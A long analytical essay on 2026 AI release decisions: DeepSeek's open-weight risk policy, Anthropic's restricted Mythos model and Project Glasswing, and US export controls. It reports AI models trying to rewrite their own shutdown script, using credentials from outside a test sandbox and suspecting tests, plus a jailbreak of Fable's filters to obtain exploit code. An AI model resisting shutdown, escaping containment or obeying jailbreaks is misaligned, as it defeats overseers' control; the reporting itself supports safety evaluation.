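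A limited release of weights can easily become a public one, as Meta found in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In July Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

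### The policy of December 2026

DeepSeek set out its rules in a 12-page summary on its website. The next day, the Chinese news outlet Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) relies on copies other people had saved and gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), published a little later, still treats the rules as company policy.

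DeepSeek says that it remains committed to open weights and that the question is usually how and on what conditions to release a model. It therefore assesses hosted and downloadable versions separately. Approval to offer a model through the website or API does not cover publishing its weights.

According to Guancha, the assessment covers four risks. The first is large-scale cyberattacks. The second is chemical and biological threats, for which DeepSeek considers whether a model would make it easier to develop, obtain, release or use a weapon. The third is harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions. The fourth is loss of control, which means that a system departs from its intended goals and eventually escapes human control.

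Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that in each area the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. A model that could deceive people but shows no inclination to is a different case from one that does it regularly. Whether the safeguards are enough can depend on the channel, even for the same model, because only the hosted version has DeepSeek's filters.

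DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with existing models that people can download and with the "frontier", the most capable closed models.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
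| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented margin of safety, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Setting the levels separately for each area is sensible because a model with mediocre general scores could still be exceptionally good at manipulating people, which would put it at L3 for manipulation whatever its average score.

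The comparison may be difficult. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so DeepSeek may have to rely on published scores for some frontier models.

### Testing the model that people will download

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek plans to test the model in all four areas without the filters of its hosted service. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to examine an earlier model, the August version of V4 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews, that model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the filtered version would therefore have understated the rate that people who download the model might see.

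Those percentages count attempts to escape, not successful escapes. Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers and was substantially safer than the April version, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The researchers also warned that people with enough technical skill could get around such improvements in an open model. Someone who downloads the model can do more than remove the filters, so a cautious evaluator would also try to train away the refusals and then repeat the tests.

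Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia and DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia is only partly independent, since DeepSeek paid it and uses its framework. The assessment is still a clear improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. According to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, the company tested its models for such risks internally and did not publish the results. Publication is still rare in China. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

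### Who measures the margin of safety

The margin required at L3 is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. Suppose the red line is a model that lets an untrained person complete every step of a certain attack. If volunteers using the model still fail at several steps, the evaluators might conclude that there is a margin, but they would then have to decide whether it is wide enough.

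That is harder for published weights than for a hosted model, whose owner can tighten the rules if the margin shrinks. Published weights stay in circulation while people retrain them, connect them to better software and run them on cheaper hardware, so the margin has to cover what people may be able to do with the model years later.

DeepSeek judges this margin itself. It sets no numerical limits and says that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the ethics committee must have at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, but both groups work for DeepSeek.

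With each new model, DeepSeek promises to publish a statement that names the risks it assessed, summarises the results and gives its reasons for the release. It does not promise to publish the full analysis of the margin, so outsiders may learn that DeepSeek found a margin without being able to check it. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will strictly enforce rules they wrote for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

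This has not yet been tested in practice, because DeepSeek has not named a model that it will withhold. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it can also delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. Alibaba and Tencent have already limited abilities by releasing advanced models that are less able to carry out cyberattacks.

### How much time withholding can buy

Keeping a model's weights private matters less if people can download a model nearly as good. Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models by how long an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and combines many benchmarks in one index, put the gap at about four months.

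Later estimates of the gap are mostly longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months. It also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months, based on a comparison of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article's highest figure, nine months, is a projection of how large the gap might become if export controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further.

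These numbers come from different methods, so they do not show that the gap doubled within a year. They also measure general ability, and the delay in a single dangerous area could be shorter or longer. According to Tom's Hardware, recent Chinese models fall short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity.

Even a rough figure helps to show how much time a developer can gain by keeping weights private. Let L be the delay between the closed frontier and the best open model, and let d be the delay between the frontier and the model that a developer is thinking of withholding. If other companies keep publishing at the same pace, one of them will release an equivalent after about

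L − d

months. If L is six months, withholding a model that matches the frontier gains about six months, and withholding one that is two months behind gains four. Withholding a model that is six months behind gains nothing, because people can already download one just as good. DeepSeek's levels fit this pattern well, since they are strictest where withholding would gain the most time.

The estimate depends on what other people do. A thief could shorten the delay, and other developers could lengthen it by holding back their own models. DeepSeek's policy would matter much more if they copied it. *Red Lines* (2026), an American paper that treats advanced Chinese AI as a threat to national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. One company's restraint will not keep an ability out of circulation for long if the others keep publishing their weights.

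One weakness of the levels is that they depend on how a model compares with others. If a careless rival publishes a model that is very good at cyberattacks, DeepSeek's next model might drop from L2 to L1 in that area without being any less dangerous. According to Cheng, DeepSeek plans to record how much each release adds to the risk and how much it contributes to the cumulative total. Those records might reveal the problem.

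The L3 rule may not restrict DeepSeek much at first. Tom's Hardware reports that the leading closed model scores 65 on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. A DeepSeek model could still reach the frontier in one risk area, but L2 is likely to be the more important level for now.

A delay of several months only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time, for instance to repair software flaws that the model can find.

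### Howard's argument about power

Many people object to restricting weights because they want to use the software themselves. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a more general objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Responding to proposals that governments license the development of the most advanced models, he argued that such restrictions could be more dangerous than the misuse they were meant to prevent.

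He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm. Anyone who insists on a guarantee has to keep the full model away from the public and offer a narrow service instead. The people who keep the full model can then use it without restrictions, retrain it for any task and study how it works. They can also use it to build better models, so their lead over everyone else grows.

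Howard considers this difference in power unsustainable, because anyone who wants money or influence will try to obtain a full model. Many large companies and most governments could afford to train one, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Others could steal one or bribe an insider. Ambitious people would seek positions in the companies that own the models and the government departments that regulate them, even if well-meaning people had founded those organisations. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Restrictions would therefore leave the best technology to people with a lot of money or few scruples. Howard notes that large differences in power have in the past led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

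He would rather regulate what people do with AI. He would require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and would protect places such as chemical laboratories directly. If the full models were widely available, experts everywhere could use them to find threats and develop defences, much as many people help find flaws in open-source software.

The argument's central point has held up well, since AI companies' own staff do get earlier and freer access than their customers. His claim that restrictions are futile is weaker now that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because fewer organisations can respond to a restriction by training their own. This also makes the concentration of power he feared more likely.

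Howard also thought that limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce, partly because volunteers could pool the chips in their gaming computers. But Zhipu has delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips, according to a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware cites. If that is right, such limits can slow even a well-funded company, at least for a while.

### Researchers and smaller countries

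Open weights let auditors study a model's internal workings without needing permission that the owner could later withdraw. Other researchers can then repeat the tests on exactly the same file, which may be impossible with a hosted model if the owner has changed it since.

A hospital or a government ministry can run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep confidential data there. A small country that cannot afford to train a leading model may have no other way to get one that no foreign company or government can switch off. The country would still need enough hardware to run the model and skilled people to maintain it.

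A small country that moved from an American API to Chinese weights would gain some independence, but it would still depend on Chinese developers to publish the next version, and it would lose part of that independence if they stopped. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial role in the country's open-weight models and may not continue. They also expect that worldwide use of these models may change which countries rely on which suppliers.

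### When attackers have the advantage

Howard argues that most people are not criminals and that many honest users can defend society against a few dishonest ones. This defense works well against harms that grow with the number of criminals and leave time to respond. If a million people download a model and ten use it for fraud, banks can use the same model to detect the fraud, and society can survive the cases they miss.

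An honest majority of users offers much less protection against a deadly pathogen. Suppose ten of a million users want to release one, and the model gives each of them an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The other 999,990 users do not reduce that chance just by being honest. They would have to prevent the attack, or produce and distribute a treatment quickly enough to limit the damage.

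Howard's answer would be to secure the equipment an attacker needs, such as machines that make DNA. He admits this could be a big job but considers it smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. He may be right, but laboratories would have to secure all their machines before a model makes such an attack much easier, and a developer can publish such a model long before they finish.

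Open weights can help both defenders and attackers in cybersecurity. Defenders can use a model to find flaws in their own software, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. DeepSeek counts this among the benefits of open weights. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired system, and hospitals and small businesses may take months to install an update. A release could therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, which is a reason to give defenders access before the weights are published.

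These differences are a good reason to judge each area separately, as DeepSeek does. A strong case for publishing a model that excels at mathematics or translation does little to justify publishing one that excels at designing pathogens.

### Publishing, hosting or keeping the model inside

Publishing a model gives everyone the same file, including attackers. It spreads the benefits widely, though companies with plenty of computing power get more out of it than individuals. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use, so cloud companies could offer the model independently of DeepSeek. Publishing also benefited DeepSeek by making it popular.

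Inc. Russia expects that if DeepSeek hosts a model but withholds the weights, businesses will become more dependent on its cloud service, while those that must keep data on their own computers could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI. DeepSeek would therefore have both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold a model, and its ethics committee includes product and operations staff. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had mattered more, as they did with GPT-3.

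DeepSeek could also decide neither to publish a model's weights nor to host it. Its staff might then be the only people able to use the model, for example to develop the next one, and outsiders might not know what it could do. The policy covers weight releases and services through the website and API, so withholding a model from both would not by itself limit how the company used it.

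## Claude Mythos Preview: a company chooses who may use its model

DeepSeek has only said when it might withhold a model, but Anthropic withheld one, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in April 2026. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to offer to the public even through the company's own servers. Instead, it chose about 50 organisations and let them use the model.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

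Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker crash a computer, steal data or take control. The attacker also needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Writing one used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, but AI models can now do it in hours, according to *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, an October Reuters report in The Indian Express.

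Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that can do both jobs. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

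The improvement in writing exploits was even greater. Anthropic's next-best model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181.

Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability to write and reason about code, which suggests they would be hard to remove without making the model worse at programming. Filtering requests is also difficult, because an engineer testing her own company's server may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

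Some people suspected a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. The software developer Simon Willison thought the caution was justified, though he granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD repair himself and found a change from March in code that was otherwise about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the file-transfer tool curl, who used to get mostly worthless AI-written bug reports but had recently begun to receive good ones. The case for caution was stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because Mythos Preview had already found and exploited real flaws in tests, whereas OpenAI had to guess how people might misuse its model.

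### What Project Glasswing asked of its partners

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing and listed itself among the 12 launch partners. The other 11 were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic said the purpose was to give their defenders "a head start".

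Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

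On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes many of them as suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

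### Ten thousand flaws, and how many were fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company claimed that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing the model.

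Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000, because software companies usually keep a vulnerability secret for up to 90 days to repair it before attackers learn of it. There is good reason for this secrecy, but it means that the evidence for the figure comes largely from Anthropic and its partners.

There is better evidence for a separate search, in which Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms checked most of the findings in a sample, and Anthropic checked a few itself.

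| Open-source findings by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by the firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired, out of those reported | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but the model overrated the severity of many. If the sample is typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 findings are as serious as the model estimated. Nobody had checked 175 of the 530 reports, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly.

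Only 14% of the reported high or critical flaws had been repaired. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), quotes Anthropic's count for flaws of every severity on the same day, which was 97 known repairs out of 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, or 6%.

These were early figures. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon and suspected that it had missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Businesses can repair their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

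The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately and found in April that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The result supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but the network was small and weakly defended, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

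### Uninvited users on the first day

Before the project began, Anthropic's draft blog post about the model leaked because of human error and a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

On the day of the announcement, a small group of unauthorised people gained access to the model through a contractor's environment. The public learned of this two weeks later, on 21 April, from a Bloomberg report that The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises. The group had used the model regularly since gaining access. It gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, so Anthropic had apparently not yet cut off its access.

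Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. The group described its motive as curiosity and used the model for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

Anthropic was lucky that the group that got in was not more dangerous. It could still cut the group off, but a more dangerous one might have obtained working exploits by then. Each partner and contractor is another possible way in, and the June expansion roughly quadrupled the number of partners. The security requirements for new partners were therefore essential, although Anthropic has to rely on each partner to keep meeting them.

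### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had repeated that position a week before the release, saying it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it had nearly finished them by then or later settled for weaker ones than it had described.

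The public version was called Claude Fable 5 and the restricted one Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both used the same underlying model, but that Fable had strict safeguards and Mythos lacked some of them. A US government order interrupted access to both three days later. Anthropic has since kept separate public and restricted versions, and it released version 5.2 of each on 9 November.

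Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit for a flaw in her company's server so she can see how serious the flaw is. A filter classifies the request as high-risk and blocks it, and an older, less capable Claude model answers instead. If Anthropic has verified her organisation, she can send the same request to Mythos 5.2. Under a third option, companies benefit from Mythos but cannot give it instructions.

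| Version 5.2 | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anyone | The full model, except for high-risk security work and most biology research |
| Mythos through Claude Security | Business customers on the Enterprise plan | A list of flaws in their own code, with suggested repairs |
| Mythos directly | Organisations that pass a verification programme | The model with fewer safeguards |

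Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the Claude Security route, which opened to Mythos on 21 August. It argues that the danger is greatest when users can steer the model themselves, and that someone who receives only a list of repairs has much less opportunity to misuse it. This seems right, and the approach resembles the restricted outputs in Drexler's services. However, a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the route's safety depends heavily on whether customers scan only their own code.

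In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because it could result from fewer false alarms or from more missed attacks.

The restricted model is not always much better than the public ones. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The two were roughly equal on the company's other security tests, according to a footnote mentioned in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). For security work, then, verified customers mainly benefit from not being blocked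 by the safeguards.

Vetting customers also doesn't prevent harm the model might cause by itself. Anthropic tested for this by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and giving them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so they may behave differently in real use.

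OpenAI restricts its strongest security model similarly, through a programme called Daybreak. By August the programme had two tiers, Blue for defenders and Red for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. In November OpenAI began offering some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level on its own risk scale, and by default accepts requests only from approved networks. The company also supports a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Anthropic's two versions differ mainly in their safeguards, whereas OpenAI gives approved users a model that is better at security work. The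 Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers complain the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies might release their models without safeguards against misuse.

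On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated network with stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview had overcome in April. They succeeded in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in for them to find. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result does not measure what the public can do with them. But it shows that OpenAI had caught up before Anthropic's window opened, since OpenAI was already offering GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November.

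OpenAI is only one rival, and it released its models with safeguards. An open-weight model of the same ability would be more worrying. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates how far the best such model, GLM-5.3, trails the closed frontier. At a constant lag, an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November. This date is rough, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open models might take longer to match it.

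Counting from April exaggerates the time most defenders had. The launch partners had about seven months before GPT-6 Cyber appeared, the organisations that joined in June had about five, and companies that got Mythos through Claude Security had less than three. After getting access, they still had to find each flaw, repair it and get users to install the new version. For a flaw found on 22 May, the usual 90-day repair period would end on 20 August. A hospital that took another three months to install the repair would be vulnerable until 20 November.

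Some defenders used the time well. An engineer at Mozilla told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results, and OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox. A head start with one model therefore cannot make software safe from the next, so defenders need continuing access to models at least as good as those the attackers have.

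By autumn, repairs were themselves causing disruption. In October researchers disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and some government bodies took their websites offline because they could not make repairs quickly enough. The number of flaws discovered had doubled in a year, partly because of AI, according to research cited by The Indian Express. In November an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, failed while staff were repairing a flaw found with heavy AI assistance. It was the only one of several large outages that anyone had publicly tied to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

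Experts disagree about how bad this is. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes the security writer Nicole Perlroth, who warned that attackers now find and exploit flaws far faster than companies can repair them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, argued that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard to exploit. If he is right, a count of discovered flaws overstates both the danger and Glasswing's benefit.

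Withholding the model still seems to have been the right decision. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, attackers could have started searching for vulnerabilities on the same day as the volunteers who had to fix them. The restriction gave maintainers months to make repairs, but they were overloaded within the first few weeks. At that point, extra money for repairs might have done more good than extra searches. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, but it provides credits for using Claude, which projects cannot use to pay maintainers.

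### Choosing who gets protection first

All 11 outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and other partners sell security products that early access could improve. Anthropic did not publish a full list of participants. According to Tech Brew, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect America's critical systems, had no access in April, while the NSA was reportedly using the model.

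ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that Anthropic did not name the partners or countries it added in June either. The new partners reportedly included Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, so the project had begun to reach beyond American companies.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give different users different levels of access. Its objection is about accountability: who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is refused. Countries that feel left out may build their own models or turn to open-weight ones from China, which would weaken the restriction because Anthropic cannot control who uses those models.

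Anthropic answers partly that it chose organisations whose software protects the most people. This is convincing for Linux or a major browser, since a repair helps users in every country. It is less convincing for a bank's or a power company's private systems, where a repair mainly helps that company and its customers. A small country's electricity network might never meet a test based on 100 million people, even if an attack would leave the whole country without power.

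Anthropic also presents the restriction as temporary. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and in October it opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access. It had suggested in April that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over such work, but in November it was still vetting the organisations itself.

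## The US orders of June 2026: a government decides who may use a model

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's two newest models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

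### Ten days from a voluntary review to a ban

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary pre-release review of powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

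Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence. He relied on older export laws, so the requirement did not strictly contradict the executive order. But a developer who had read the order as a promise not to require licences would have been wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
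| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

### How asking a question became an export

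Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They can also apply within the United States. If an American engineer in Chicago shows controlled designs to a Canadian colleague there, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export".

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The licence requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

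Mayer Brown doubts that existing law authorizes the orders. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had applied to model weights, but Anthropic's customers received only answers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

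A rule about nationality led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreigners inside the US, such as the Canadian in Chicago. Many requests also come from other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal tools and automated agents may send requests on behalf of foreign staff. If Fable had 100 million foreign users, even a check that identified 99% of them would have left a million with access but no licence.

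The government could stop all use so quickly only because Anthropic hosted the models instead of publishing their weights. A host can withdraw a model, and anyone who can give the host orders can have the model withdrawn.

### The case for the ban, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on the letter. He acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

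Anthropic replied on the day of the ban with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

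Anthropic later tried the exploit on eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The models listed in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) include the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon or the government could easily repeat the test. If the result is right, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence, which could get it from a Chinese model.

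The jailbreak may have worried officials mainly because it suggested that more serious ones would follow. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, so only the safeguards keep the public from using what Anthropic describes as the best model for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. An official who feared that a minor jailbreak would soon lead to a major one had a reason to act quickly.

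That is a better argument for briefly suspending the model to test it than for a rule about nationality. Such a rule doesn't stop a foreign intelligence officer from borrowing an American's account, and it doesn't cover American criminals. It did shut out a hospital engineer in Toronto. Mayer Brown acknowledges that public information supports the worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, and the firm calls applying it to all foreign nationals unprecedented.

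Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

The ban also interrupted security work. A few participants in Project Glasswing had just received Mythos 5, and they lost access to it for two weeks. The ban's effect on attackers is much less clear.

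### What changed before Fable came back

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's filters, or classifiers, to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. The company maintains that Amazon's technique only got requests within this margin past the filters and did not unlock anything specific to Mythos.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for misuse.

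The changed safeguards raise more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate for the old safeguards, the department's own experts thought more highly of them than the ban suggested.

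Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

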